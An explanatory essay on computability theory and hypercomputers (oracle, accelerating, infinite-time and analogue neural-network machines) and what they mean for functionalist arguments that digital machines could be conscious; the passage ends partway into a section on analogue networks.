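# Hypercomputation and functionalist arguments for conscious machines

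## Turing machines, functionalism and the case for substrate independence

Functionalism is the view that a mind depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. Functionalists who believe conscious machines are possible usually argue that a digital computer could reproduce the organisation of a brain, and so could have whatever mind comes with that organisation. But a digital computer can compute only what a Turing machine can. If something in the brain is beyond Turing machines, a digital computer could not fully reproduce the brain's organisation, and the argument fails. The obvious replacement for the digital computer is then a hypercomputer, an idealised machine that would compute functions no Turing machine can.

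### Turing machines and the halting problem

A Turing machine, which the English mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936, is an abstract device that follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape, one step at a time. In Copeland's *The Broad Conception of Computation*, the tape is divided into squares that hold one symbol each, and the machine has a head that stands over a single square. The head contains an indicator whose setting is the machine's "state". The head can read the symbol beneath it, replace it, move one square left or right, change state, or halt. For a given state and symbol, each rule specifies which symbol to write, which state to enter (possibly the same one), and whether to then move or halt.

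A Turing machine needs only two rules to add one to a number written as a row of strokes. When it reads a stroke, it leaves it and moves right; when it reads a blank, it writes a stroke and halts. Given five strokes, it moves to the end of the row, adds a sixth and halts. If the second rule were to leave the blank and move right, the machine would never halt.

A function assigns one value to each input. It is Turing-computable if some Turing machine produces that value for every input in finitely many steps. Addition of whole numbers is Turing-computable, and so is anything a commercial supercomputer computes. Copeland points out that the Turing machine has an advantage over the supercomputer because its memory never runs out. Turing also showed that a single "universal" machine can simulate any other Turing machine whose table is written in code on its tape.

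Turing machines nevertheless cannot compute most functions on the whole numbers. Each machine has a finite table, and all the finite tables can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but there are too many functions for any such list. The best-known function that Turing machines cannot compute comes from the halting problem, the task of determining, for any Turing machine and input, whether the run ever stops. Watching a run will eventually show that it stops, if it does, but a run that has gone on for a billion steps may stop at the next one or never. Assuming that some Turing machine can solve the halting problem leads to a contradiction, so none can.

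1. Number the Turing machines. Let *h*(*n*, *m*) be 1 if machine number *n* eventually halts on input *m*, and 0 if it runs for ever.
2. Suppose that some Turing machine, H, computes *h*. For every *n* and *m*, H halts with the right answer.
3. Build a second machine, D, out of H. Given a number *n*, D copies it and runs H on the pair (*n*, *n*), to find out whether machine *n* halts when its input is its own number. If H delivers 1, D goes into an endless loop. If H delivers 0, D halts.
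4. D is only H with a few extra lines in its table, so D is itself a Turing machine and has a number, *d*.
5. Now give D the input *d*. If D halts on *d*, then *h*(*d*, *d*) is 1, so H delivers 1 and D loops for ever. If D runs for ever on *d*, then *h*(*d*, *d*) is 0, so H delivers 0 and D halts.
6. D therefore halts on *d* exactly when it does not. There can be no such machine as D, and since D follows directly from H, there can be no H.

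Logicians call this a diagonal argument. The values of *h* can be laid out in a grid with a row for each machine and a column for each input. D reverses every entry along the diagonal, so its behaviour differs from each row in at least one place, yet D would have to be one of the rows.

The function *h* has one correct answer for each pair of numbers. For many pairs, such as those for the two stroke machines above, a person can find it at a glance, but no Turing machine can give the answer for every pair.

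### Two theses and a fallacy

The Church–Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can compute whatever a person with pencil, paper and unlimited time can calculate by a step-by-step method that requires no ingenuity. Because "step-by-step method" is an everyday notion, the support for the thesis is mostly indirect. The American logician Alonzo Church, Turing and others tried to make the notion precise in quite different ways, and all their attempts picked out the same functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, this surprised them, and they took it as evidence that they had succeeded. Also, no one knows of a counterexample.

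The physical Church–Turing thesis is a separate and stronger claim that no physical system can exceed the computational power of a Turing machine. A bold version covers every physical process, and a modest one covers only those usable for computing. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to assess whether AI systems are conscious, states the thesis in terms of simulation. In its version, a Turing machine could in principle work out how any physical system will develop, to any desired accuracy, from the laws of physics and the system's starting conditions. Because this is a claim about nature, a discovery in physics could refute it without affecting the original thesis, which concerns what people can calculate with pencil and paper.

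People often infer from the Church–Turing thesis, together with the assumption that the mind is some sort of mechanism, that the mind is a computer or that a Turing machine could simulate it. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, follows Copeland in calling this inference the Church–Turing fallacy. Piccinini finds perhaps the earliest case in John von Neumann, who argued in 1951 that a finite network of idealised neurons could realise any behaviour that one can describe completely and unambiguously. A later case comes from the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, who wrote in 1990 that a standard computer, with enough memory and time, can compute "any rule-governed input–output function". The halting function is a counterexample, because it follows a definite rule but no standard computer can compute it.

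A related argument is valid. If the brain's activity is calculation by a step-by-step method, then by the Church–Turing thesis some Turing machine computes the same functions. But the premise about the brain is the point at issue. It could be false because the brain computes something that no Turing machine can, or because the brain does not compute at all. Piccinini gives the stomach as an example of a mechanism that does not perform computations.

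Some philosophers have argued for the missing premise. Judson Webb argued in 1980 that a human being has only finitely many internal states and can distinguish only finitely many states of the environment, much as Turing had assumed of a person doing a calculation. Piccinini replies that Turing assumed this because someone following written instructions must keep the steps distinct to avoid losing track of them. That reason doesn't apply outside calculation, and neuroscientists routinely describe neural mechanisms with continuous quantities, which have infinitely many values. Daniel Dennett argued instead that a good psychological theory must break the mind down into parts so simple that they need no intelligence, and that what such parts do will always fall under the Church-Turing thesis. Piccinini accepts this for theories that explain behaviour by procedures. But a theory can also explain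 behaviour by components and their arrangement, as physiologists explain digestion, and such an explanation includes no procedure to which the thesis could apply.

The physical thesis, in its bold form, would close the gap, since brains are physical systems. Piccinini thinks this would achieve little, because it would make the brain computational only in the sense that the weather is, and psychologists who liken the mind to a computer want to say what is special about minds. His objection is fair against those psychologists, but it weakens the case for conscious machines much less. That case doesn't require the brain to be a computer in any distinctive sense, so long as a computer can reproduce whatever in the brain matters to the mind.

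### Functionalism and computational functionalism

Hilary Putnam, the American philosopher who did most to bring Turing machines into the philosophy of mind, developed the view in a series of papers in the 1960s. In *Robots* (Putnam, 1964), he imagines robots that discover, after centuries of science, that one of them "sees red" whenever a certain two-state circuit inside it, flip-flop 72, is on. The robots' philosophers then disagree about whether seeing red is the same thing as having flip-flop 72 on. Putnam had used a similar story in 1960 to argue that the logical side of the mind–body problem would arise for any computing system that uses language, builds theories and must investigate to learn its own make-up.

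In *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, Putnam (1975) proposed that pain is a functional state of a whole organism. He defined functional states using a "probabilistic automaton", which resembles a Turing machine but has sensory inputs and motor outputs in place of a tape. Its machine table gives, for each combination of state and inputs, the probability of each next state and of each output. A system has that table as its functional organisation if it has distinct states related in the way the table specifies, whatever those states consist of. Putnam hypothesised that every organism capable of pain has a functional organisation of a certain kind, and that it is in pain when and only when its inputs belong to a certain subset. He did not claim to know the kind, but he expected it to include preferences, an ability to learn from experience, and sensors that normally signal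 damage to the body. He added a clause to keep a swarm of bees from counting as a single thing that feels pain.

Putnam was arguing against the theory that pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain. A defender of that theory has to find one such state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all share when in pain, that any extraterrestrial capable of pain would share as well, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. The same must hold for every other psychological state. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that a mammal and an octopus can both be hungry while their brains are in different physical-chemical states, in which case the theory fails.

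Functionalism is the view that mental states are fixed by functional organisation, the pattern of causal relations among a system's inputs, inner states and outputs. Computational functionalism is the narrower view that the relevant organisation is computational. Putnam's papers contain both views, because he described the organisation as a machine table, but one can accept functionalism without accepting the computational version. Chandaria and colleagues give the example of a biological functionalist, who holds that the role of pain includes its effects on hormones and on the regulation of the body, not only data processing.

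Bishop and Nasuto reject the computational view, and in *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) they reconstruct Putnam's argument for it as an inference to the best explanation. Different hardware can realise the same Turing machine, and different organisms can realise the same psychological state. On this reconstruction, the neatest explanation of both facts is that Turing machines specify the psychological states. The inference is suggestive at most, since springs, pendulums and quartz crystals can all drive a clock, and that alone does not make timekeeping a form of computation.

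Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* that computational functionalism can mean either that consciousness depends on the function a system computes or that it depends on the algorithm the system uses. Different algorithms can compute the same function. For example, you can sort a list by repeatedly swapping neighbouring items, or by splitting it, sorting the halves and merging them. Turing's suggestion that a machine is intelligent if it converses well enough fits the first reading. Most recent defenders of computational functionalism, including David Chalmers, intend the second.

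### Implementation and simulation

Functionalism needs an account of when a physical system has an abstract table of states. A system implements a computation when its causal states mirror the computation's states, including those it would enter on other inputs. Putnam (who had by then turned against his earlier view) and John Searle argued that almost every physical system implements every finite computation, since one can pair the successive states of a wall or a rock with the steps of a program after the fact. Shagrir points out in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that if they are right, and if implementing the right computation is enough for a mind, then minds are almost everywhere. The standard defence against this argument is the requirement about other inputs. A rock's states may match one run of an adding machine, but they would not have changed if the numbers had been different.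 Campero and colleagues report that philosophers still dispute whether such defences succeed.

A machine simulates a system by computing a description of how the system behaves, and it may or may not share the system's functional organisation. Searle observed in 1980 that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody drenched, and Bishop and Nasuto take this to reveal a general gulf between formal description and physical fact. But a computer that simulates a pocket calculator really does add, because adding consists in getting from numbers to their sum. Functionalists and their critics disagree about whether consciousness is more like rain or more like addition, so the rainstorm example cannot settle the question by itself.

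### The standard argument

With these terms the usual case for a conscious digital machine comes to four premises.

1. The brain's relevant dynamics, the changes of state on which its mental life depends, are computable by a Turing machine.
2. A machine that people could actually build and run is able to carry out the computation.
3. Carrying it out preserves the functional organisation on which mental states depend.
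4. That organisation suffices for consciousness.

If all four hold, a suitably programmed computer would be conscious. The first three are conditions set out by Chandaria and colleagues, who call them in-principle computability, tractable computability and functional preservation. They say that computational functionalism rests on these conditions, but it seems more accurate to say that the step from functionalism to conscious digital computers does. Someone who rejected the first premise could no longer conclude by this argument that a programmed computer would be conscious, but could still believe that organisation makes the mind.

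The physical Church–Turing thesis would imply the first premise, but the premise is weaker because it concerns only brains, and only what in them is relevant to the mind. The premise also doesn't require a simulation to predict exactly what a brain will do. Piccinini notes that many complex systems are chaotic, so even a tiny error in the starting conditions grows until the simulation no longer matches the real system. A simulated brain might soon diverge from its original for that reason and still be organised in the same way, just as the brains of twins diverge while both remain brains. The premise would be false if no Turing machine could even approximate some process that matters to the mind, or if the exact, non-computable values of such a process made a difference. Roger Penrose has argued that there is such a process in physics, and Hava Siegelmann has shown that certain idealised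 neural networks would have one.

A Turing machine has unlimited tape and time, but the second premise does not allow for either. Chandaria and colleagues worry about quantum systems, because the computing resources needed to simulate them on an ordinary computer grow exponentially with the number of particles. A general quantum state of 300 two-state particles takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers to write down, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. If mental life depended on quantum effects of that kind across large parts of the brain, the first premise could be true but of no practical use.

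The third premise is easy to overlook because a machine can produce the right outputs without having the right internal workings. Chandaria and colleagues describe an example, due to Findlay and others, from integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on how much causal power a system has over itself as a whole, measured as Φ. A small network of four two-state units has a Φ of 391.25 in the theory's unit, while a computer of 117 units, built to produce exactly the same outputs, has a Φ below 6. The example is relevant even to those who reject the theory, because the two devices also run different algorithms, so a computational functionalist who cares about algorithms will not count them as the same either. Putnam described a cruder version of the problem in 1964. He argued that a robot that had only a library of ready-made responses could not learn anything its programmer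 did not know, and so would not share human psychology, however well it talked.

Functionalists have to argue for the fourth premise separately, because computability has no bearing on it. Shagrir quotes Chalmers's strong claim that the right computational structure is sufficient for having a mind. Putnam was more guarded. He held that if the brain is a neural net with a certain program, a robot with a net of flip-flops wired like a human being's neurons would have exactly the same psychology as a human being, but he treated whether it would be conscious as a further question. The mechanical mice that Claude Shannon built to learn their way about had a psychology in Putnam's sense, but nobody thought they were conscious. Putnam considered the arguments that robots could not be conscious bad, and arguments that they would be "just about nonexistent". Functionalists have since offered some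 arguments that they would be. In the best known, a surgeon replaces a brain's neurons one at a time. Opponents such as Bishop and Nasuto hold that consciousness depends on the self-maintaining, metabolic activity of a living body, and that no computation, however faithful, amounts to that activity.

Materialists and dualists can both accept the premise. A dualist who thinks experience is something over and above the physical can hold that, by a law of nature, the right organisation always brings experience with it. Campero and colleagues cite Chalmers as someone who has argued for this view.

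### Three strengths of substrate independence

The argument's conclusion is a form of substrate independence, the claim that the same mind could be realised in different materials. "Could" has at least three meanings here.

The weakest version of substrate independence is that another realisation is metaphysically possible: something unlike a brain could have had the same mind, perhaps under quite different laws of nature. Putnam gave an example when he remarked that a body together with a soul, "if such things there be", could have the functional organisation he had in mind. For this version, the example works even if the actual laws of nature rule out souls.

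A stronger claim is that another realisation is possible under the actual laws of nature. Putnam's flip-flop robot would be an example, if his assumption about the brain is correct. No known law forbids a net of electronic switches wired like a particular human brain, although nobody has the wiring diagram or any prospect of building such a net.

The strongest claim is that someone could build another realisation, for example a program running on data-centre chips. This is the claim at issue when people ask whether AI systems might be conscious in the coming decades, and it is the only one of the three that needs the second premise. The difference in strength matters when weighing objections. Campero and colleagues distinguish arguments that digital consciousness is strictly impossible from arguments that it faces severe practical obstacles. A proof that the necessary computation would outlast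 the sun would be a practical obstacle, so it would rule out the data-centre program but not Putnam's robot.

A failure of the first premise would be more serious. If no Turing machine can compute a function, adding speed or memory to a digital computer would not help, because Turing machines already have unlimited memory and no time limit. The functionalist would then have to look for something other than a digital computer with the brain's organisation. The question is whether a more powerful idealised machine, one that computes what Turing machines cannot, can replace the computer and repair the argument.

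## What a hypercomputer is, and what it is not

A hypercomputer is any machine, real or notional, that can compute at least one function that no Turing machine can. The word comes from a 1999 article in *Scientific American* by Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, though the idea goes back to Turing. Speed and size don't matter, because a Turing machine has unlimited time and tape. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, some Turing-computable functions may need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe. Having that much memory still wouldn't make a computer a hypercomputer. But a machine that correctly solved every instance of the halting problem would be a hypercomputer even if each instance took it a century.

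The function must also have infinitely many inputs. A programmer can write any finite list of answers into a Turing machine's table, so a single yes-or-no question is never beyond Turing machines in this sense. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. One Turing machine prints "yes" and halts, another prints "no" and halts, and one of them is right, whether or not anybody knows which. Even a function with infinitely many inputs can be Turing-computable. One example is the function that tells, for any *n*, whether the decimal digits of π contain *n* consecutive 7s, a task that Copeland's *Accelerating Turing Machines* (2002) lists among those commonly thought impossible for Turing machines. Either π contains runs of 7s of every length, and the answer is always yes, or it has a longest run, and the answer is yes up to that length and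 no beyond it. A very simple machine computes the function in either case. The halting function is not Turing-computable, since the diagonal argument shows that every Turing machine fails on at least one input.

A hypercomputer would not refute the Church–Turing thesis, which is only about pencil-and-paper calculation. Müller (2011), in *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks*, suggests that people who reject or reinterpret the thesis because of such machines are often attacking a straw man. A hypercomputer that somebody could build and use would refute the physical Church–Turing thesis, even in its modest version, but a merely notional one would refute neither thesis.

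### Oracle machines

Turing described the first hypercomputers in his 1938 doctoral thesis. He added a device he called an oracle to an ordinary Turing machine. The oracle answers a fixed, infinite set of yes-or-no questions about whole numbers. Ord's *Hypercomputation* (2002), a survey of ten kinds of hypercomputer, explains how the machine consults its oracle.

1. The machine prints a marker on two squares of its tape. The number of squares between the markers is the question.
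2. The machine enters a special "call" state, which passes the number to the oracle.
3. The oracle puts the machine into one state if the number belongs to the oracle's set, and into a different state if it does not.
4. The machine follows its table from there, and may consult the oracle again later.

Turing wrote only that the oracle works by "unspecified means". Copeland points out that in 1936 Turing had also left the mechanisms inside an ordinary Turing machine unspecified, when it was far from clear that anyone could build one. In both cases he wanted to sort mathematical problems by difficulty, and the engineering did not matter for that purpose.

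Suppose the oracle's set contains a code number for every pair of a Turing machine and an input on which that machine halts. The oracle machine can then compute the halting function with a single query. It can also solve the many other problems that reduce to the halting problem. To settle Goldbach's conjecture, for instance, it writes out the table of a Turing machine that tests the even numbers greater than 2 in turn and halts at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It then queries the oracle to find out whether that machine halts.

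An oracle for the halting problem needs to supply little information. Ord notes that the answers to a thousand halting questions fit into about ten binary digits, enough to state how many of the thousand runs halt. A Turing machine given that number can start all the runs in parallel and wait until that many have halted. The rest must then run forever. An upper bound on running time would also work, even a rough one. Let *S*(*n*) be the largest number of steps that any Turing machine with *n* states takes before halting, when it starts on a blank tape. Anyone who knows a number at least as large as *S*(*n*) can run such a machine for that many steps, and if it has not halted by then, it never will. (An input can be handled by adding states that write it on the tape.) It follows that no Turing-computable function stays above *S*, since otherwise a Turing machine could solve the halting problem.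 A natural process would therefore only have to produce numbers that grow fast enough to be useful as an oracle, rather than give the halting function digit by digit.

In some of the many variations, the tape starts with an infinite inscription or the machine receives new symbols from outside while it works. Ord regards these as the same resource in different forms, because any one could replace the others. Siegelmann's neural networks with real-valued weights also belong to this family if the endless digits of a weight contain the answers.

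For any function on the whole numbers, we can choose an oracle that lets a machine compute it. The oracle can simply be an infinite lookup table that stores the answer for every possible input. This seems to make the word "computable" meaningless. Copeland answers that computability is always relative to some set of basic operations, and that the set Turing chose in 1936 is not privileged. Whether a function is computable with a particular oracle is still a definite question, and often a hard one.

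### Accelerating Turing machines

An accelerating Turing machine is an ordinary Turing machine that performs each step in half the time of the step before. Unlike an oracle machine, it gets no answers from outside. Bertrand Russell described this timing in a 1914 lecture, and Ralph Blake and Hermann Weyl arrived at it independently in the 1920s. Russell disagreed when the philosopher Alice Ambrose wrote that it was logically impossible for a man to run through all the digits of π, replying that he would have called it "medically impossible".

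Turing did not specify how long a step takes, so the acceleration is consistent with his description of his machines. If the first step takes one second and each later step takes half as long as the one before, the first *k* steps take 2 − 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ seconds. That total is always less than two, so all of the infinitely many steps happen within two seconds. To find out whether Turing machine number *n* halts on input *m*, the accelerating machine proceeds as follows.

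1. It prints 0 on a square set aside for the answer.
2. It simulates machine *n* on input *m*, one step after another.
3. If the simulated machine halts, it goes back to the answer square, changes the 0 to 1 and halts.
4. If the simulated machine does not halt, it goes on simulating, and the 0 remains.

An observer with a watch reads the square after two seconds. A 1 means machine *n* halts on *m*, and a 0 means it runs forever. In another of Copeland's versions, the machine sounds a hooter if the simulation halts, so two seconds of silence mean it never halts.

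This accelerating machine appears to be a Turing machine that computes the halting function, which no Turing machine can do. Ord and Copeland find the solution in the diagonal argument, which turns a machine H that computes the halting function into a machine D that halts whenever H delivers 0. An accelerating machine cannot be turned into D, because when the simulated run is endless, it never reaches a step at which it has established the answer 0 and can act on it. It is still simulating before the two-second mark and has no steps left afterwards, so only the onlooker gets the answer.

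Copeland therefore distinguishes two senses of "compute". A machine computes a function in the internal sense if it halts with the value under its head. It computes the function in the external sense if the value is at an agreed place at the end of an agreed period. Turing's proof concerns the internal sense, and Copeland claims only the external one for accelerating machines. The agreed period must be limited. Copeland and Shagrir (2011) point out in *Do Accelerating Turing Machines Compute the Uncomputable?* that if the period were all of time, even a Turing machine working at a steady pace would compute the halting function externally, because its answer square changes at some point if and only if the simulated machine halts.

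### Thomson's lamp

The onlooker's reading also assumes that the answer square has a definite symbol on it after two seconds. James Thomson raised a doubt about this in 1954 with the example of a reading lamp that has a single button. The lamp is off when somebody first presses the button. They press it again after one minute, again after another half-minute, and so on, making infinitely many presses within two minutes. Thomson argued that the lamp cannot be on at the end, because every press that turned it on was followed by one that turned it off. But it can't be off either, because every press that turned it off was followed by one that turned it on. Since a lamp must be on or off, he concluded that nobody could complete such a series of acts.

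Paul Benacerraf found the mistake in 1962. The instructions cover only the times before the end of the second minute, so the lamp could be on or off at that point without contradicting them. Thomson accepted this and called his argument "worthless", but he still thought that anyone who describes such a device should say what state it ends in.

An accelerating Turing machine has the same gap. Its table determines each configuration from the one before, but there is no last step before the two-second mark, so the table doesn't determine the configuration at that moment. Shagrir, in *Super-Tasks, Accelerating Turing Machines and Uncomputability* (2004), concludes that a 0, a 1, a 17 or nothing at all on the answer square would be equally consistent with the table. People expect the right answer to be there because they unknowingly assume that a symbol stays on its square until the machine overwrites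 it, and that the square ends up with whatever it settled on. This added rule gives the answer square a definite final state, because the square changes at most once. No lamp could go through the infinite series of presses and satisfy the rule, because it would never settle.

Shagrir argues that the rule belongs to the device's physics, not to its Turing machine table. He thinks some accelerating devices compute the halting function, but that none does so as a Turing machine. Copeland had taken the opposite view in 1998, in *Even Turing Machines Can Compute Uncomputable Functions*.

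Copeland and Shagrir (2011) find that writers use the term "accelerating Turing machine" for different things. Some include a final stage, at the two-second mark, in the description of the machine. Copeland and Shagrir hold that a machine with this extra stage is not a Turing machine. Other writers leave the stage out, and the machine they describe does not compute the halting function in the internal sense. Copeland and Shagrir say that it does compute the function in the external sense on a "realist" conception of Turing machines, which they think was closer to Turing's own, but not on a "purist" one.

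Much of this disagreement is about terminology. Both philosophers accept that one can consistently describe a device that displays the halting function, and that it includes something besides a table of rules, such as a clock, a hooter or a rule about what lasts. For functionalism's purposes, such a device is a hypercomputer. The dispute does show that completing infinitely many steps is not enough, because something must also fix the outcome and make it available afterwards. An accelerating machine also faces physical obstacles, since its moving parts would eventually have to travel faster than light or over ever smaller distances. Physicists who take the idea seriously have looked instead to curved spacetimes in which the machine itself need not speed up.

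### Infinite-time Turing machines

Joel Hamkins and Andy Lewis built the missing rule into their infinite-time Turing machine. The machine goes through steps 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and after all of these it reaches a stage that mathematicians call ω. It can then continue to ω + 1, ω + 2 and, after another infinite series of steps, ω·2. At an ordinary step, the machine follows its table. Stages such as ω and ω·2, which have no step immediately before them, are limit stages, and Ord gives the rule for them.

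1. The head returns to the first square, and the machine enters a special "limit" state.
2. A square shows 0 if it was 0 from some point on.
3. A square shows 1 if it was 1 from some point on, or if it kept changing for ever.

Thomson's lamp would be on under the last clause. That clause also lets the machine determine, by reading one square, whether there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes, such as 11 and 13, that differ by two. The machine searches for these pairs and flashes its first square from 0 to 1 and back whenever it finds one. If there are only finitely many pairs, the flashing stops and the square shows 0 at stage ω. If there are infinitely many, the flashing never stops and the square shows 1 at stage ω.

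An infinite-time machine can read the answer at stage ω and change it at the next step, which an accelerating machine cannot do. Ord considers accelerating machines whose answer squares start at 0 and may change only once. They compute the halting function but not its opposite, which gives 1 for runs that never halt, although swapping 0 and 1 is about the simplest operation there is. Ord thinks it highly implausible that physical computing has exactly this limit, since people can feed the output of one physical machine into another.

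Ord proves that such a machine needs fewer than ω² steps (an infinite series of infinite series) to decide whether any given sentence of arithmetic is true. This doesn't contradict Gödel's 1931 theorem that no consistent formal system proves all the truths of arithmetic, because a formal system in Gödel's sense has no more power than a Turing machine. The hypercomputer's memory must hold infinitely many symbols at once. A finite approximation of the tape wouldn't be enough, because the outcome of a run can depend on whether there is a single 1 among infinitely many 0s.

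### The hypercomputer's own halting problem

These devices can solve the halting problem for Turing machines, but most of them have a halting problem of their own that they cannot solve. An oracle machine is "first-order" if its oracle answers questions about whether Turing machines halt. First-order machines can also halt or run forever, and no first-order machine can determine, for every first-order machine, which it will do.

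These machines can be numbered. Let *h*₁(*n*, *m*) be 1 if first-order machine number *n* halts on input *m*, and 0 if it does not. No first-order machine computes *h*₁, for the same reason that no Turing machine computes *h*. If one did, we could again add lines to its table to make a machine D that halts on its own number exactly when it does not. D would itself be a first-order machine, because the added lines leave the oracle unchanged.

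The argument works with any other fixed oracle, since it doesn't depend on which questions the oracle answers. A first-order machine can still compute the original function *h*, and Copeland checks that the argument does not rule this out. One can build a D out of a first-order machine that computes *h*, but this D uses the oracle, so it is not a Turing machine, and its number is not the number of any Turing machine. Copeland defines *h* to be 0 for such numbers, so D receives a 0 when it runs on its own number, and it halts. There is no contradiction, because the 0 does not mean that D fails to halt.

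An oracle for *h*₁ produces second-order machines, which solve the halting problem of first-order machines but not their own, and the series continues without end. Logicians call the step from one oracle to the next the "jump". Two oracles have the same degree if a machine equipped with either could compute the answers of the other. Some degrees cannot be ranked against each other, because neither oracle enables a machine to compute the other's answers. No single oracle enables machines to compute every function on the whole numbers, because each machine is defined by a finite table and there are more functions than finite tables.

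The argument applies only to machines that can act on their own results. Accelerating Turing machines can't, so they escape it. They halt in exactly the same cases as ordinary Turing machines, so in the external sense they compute their own halting function. Copeland also describes a larger machine, in which an ordinary Turing machine uses accelerating ones as its oracle, with a clock to time them and a fresh copy for every query. This larger machine can act on their results, and it has a halting problem of its own. Copeland places it among the first-order machines, at the bottom of the series.

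The machines must also have finite descriptions, so that the description of one can serve as the input to another. Ord discusses Turing machines with infinitely many states, which don't meet this requirement. For every function from whole numbers to 0 and 1, some machine of this kind computes it, because the machine's table can list all the answers. But specifying the infinite table is no easier than computing the function.

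A functionalist who appeals to hypercomputers therefore has to say how much computational power is needed. If some process in the brain followed *h*₁, neither a laptop nor a machine with an oracle for the ordinary halting problem could reproduce it. The claim that the brain is a hypercomputer does not specify which of infinitely many kinds of machine the brain would be.

### Quantum and random computing

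Some machines, most famously quantum computers, differ greatly from Turing machines but compute only functions that a Turing machine can also compute. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer by storing one number for every possible combination of values of the quantum computer's units, and updating these numbers at each step to whatever precision the result requires. There are soon too many numbers for any real computer to store, but a Turing machine has unlimited tape. Copeland notes that quantum Turing machines compute only Turing-computable functions, even though a person with pencil and paper could not perform all their basic operations. Proposals for quantum hypercomputers add something to the standard model of quantum computing. Cristian Calude and Boris Pavlov, for example, suggested a way to carry out infinitely many steps in parallel.

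A machine that tosses a fair coin forever and prints the results will, with probability one, print a sequence that no Turing machine could. There are only countably many Turing machines, so the sequences they can print are a vanishingly small share of those the coin could produce. But the coin-tossing machine doesn't help solve the halting problem or any other problem set in advance, because nobody can choose which sequence it prints. Ord calls this a degenerate form of hypercomputation. If a machine with a coin must instead give the right answer to each input with a probability above one half, it computes only Turing-computable functions. A Turing machine can compute the same functions by working through the possible series of tosses, adding up the probability of each output and stopping when one passes one half.

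A device that answered each halting question correctly 51 per cent of the time would be a real hypercomputer. If its errors were independent, one could ask the same question many times and take the majority answer. This wouldn't work with a coin, because a coin is no more likely to give the right answer than the wrong one.

Randomness in the brain does not by itself require a hypercomputer. A Turing machine cannot generate truly random outcomes, but it can compute their probabilities whenever these follow a computable law, and a digital computer can draw on a physical source of randomness. Putnam's probabilistic automaton already allowed for chance, since its table gives only the probability of each next state. Such randomness would be an obstacle only for a functionalist who held that a mind depends on the exact sequence of random outcomes rather than on their probabilities.

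### Interactive and parallel computing

A Turing machine receives its whole input at the start, works undisturbed and gives its output at the end. Peter Wegner, a computer scientist, objected in the 1990s that real computers do not work like this, and he and Dina Goldin later disputed the belief that no model of computation could be more expressive than a Turing machine. Petters and Jung (2024), in *We should only look for the Computational Mind*, apply the point to theories of the mind. They list seven ways computing can go beyond the Turing model: interaction, concurrency (many processes at once), continuity, real time, richer input, indeterminacy and self-reflection. Some computing tasks do not consist of turning one finite input into one finite output. An operating system, for example, is meant to keep running indefinitely, and a program that recognises a double-click has to measure the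 time between two events.

Their claim is about expressive power, by which they mean the range of processes and structures that a formalism can represent, not about which functions a machine can compute. They state that none of the seven variations makes an uncomputable function computable, and they expressly reject hypercomputation. They compare the Church–Turing thesis to the claim that all bricks are equivalent, which does not imply that all houses are equivalent.

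Interaction does not let a program compute any new functions. By the time an interactive program replies, it has received only finitely many messages, which can be written one after another as a single finite input. If the program works out its reply by ordinary steps, a Turing machine given that input can work out the same reply. This is also true of a program that remembers and learns from earlier exchanges, since its memory is a result of those messages. But the Turing machine leaves out the exchange itself, in which the program's replies affect what the world sends it next.

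Similarly, a network of Turing machines running in parallel and in step can compute nothing that a single one cannot. Copeland and Richard Sylvan described networks that can compute more, in which each machine has its own irregular timing. But Ord notes that the extra power comes entirely from the timing, and disappears if the timing is itself Turing-computable. Likewise, an interactive program could produce uncomputable output if the messages from its surroundings followed an uncomputable pattern. The irregular timing and the surroundings each serve as an oracle for otherwise ordinary machinery.

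Petters and Jung conclude that explaining consciousness and meaning takes more than the operation of Turing machines. Even if they are right, this does not mean that a functionalist needs a hypercomputer, because ordinary computers already respond to interruptions, run many processes at once and keep time. Their argument bears instead on the premise that carrying out the brain's computation preserves its functional organisation. A machine that took in a recording of a lifetime's sensations in one batch and then printed out a lifetime's behaviour might compute the same function as the brain, but it would not continually interact with its surroundings as the brain does. A functionalist may well count that interaction as part of the organisation on which a mind depends.

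## Analogue neural networks with infinitely precise weights

The hypercomputer that writers most often compare to a brain is a neural network whose connection strengths can be any real numbers. *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1994) proved that such a network can compute functions that no Turing machine can. The network has a fixed, finite number of units and needs no tape or infinite number of steps. *Neural and Super-Turing Computing* (Siegelmann, 2003) presents it as a natural model of neural computing and a possible answer to Penrose's claim that the standard model of computing does not fit biological intelligence.

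### The update rule

The network has *N* units, loosely modelled on neurons. Each unit holds a number between 0 and 1, called its activation. The network is "recurrent", which means that its connections can form loops. At each tick of a clock, all the units update together by the same rule:

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = σ( Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ(*t*) + Σⱼ *b*ᵢⱼ *u*ⱼ(*t*) + *c*ᵢ )

Here *x*ⱼ(*t*) is the activation of unit *j* at time *t*, and *u*ⱼ(*t*) is the signal on input line *j*, which is always 0 or 1. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* never change. The function σ clips its argument to the range from 0 to 1, so σ(−0.3) is 0, σ(0.6) is 0.6 and σ(1.4) is 1.

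The network receives a string of 0s and 1s on one input line, one symbol per time step, while a second line signals when the string has ended. An output unit later gives a yes or a no. Input and output are therefore as discrete as a Turing machine's, and only the numbers inside the network are continuous.

### Integer and rational weights

The network's power depends on the kind of numbers used as weights. If they are all integers and the activations start at 0, the sum inside σ is always an integer, and σ turns it into 0 or 1. A network of *N* units then has at most 2ᴺ overall states, which makes it a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states and no tape. A finite automaton can tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, because it only has to remember one bit, but it cannot tell, for strings of every length, whether there are as many 0s as 1s, because it would have to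 remember the difference between the two counts, which has no upper limit. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) confirms that networks with integer weights are essentially equivalent to finite automata.

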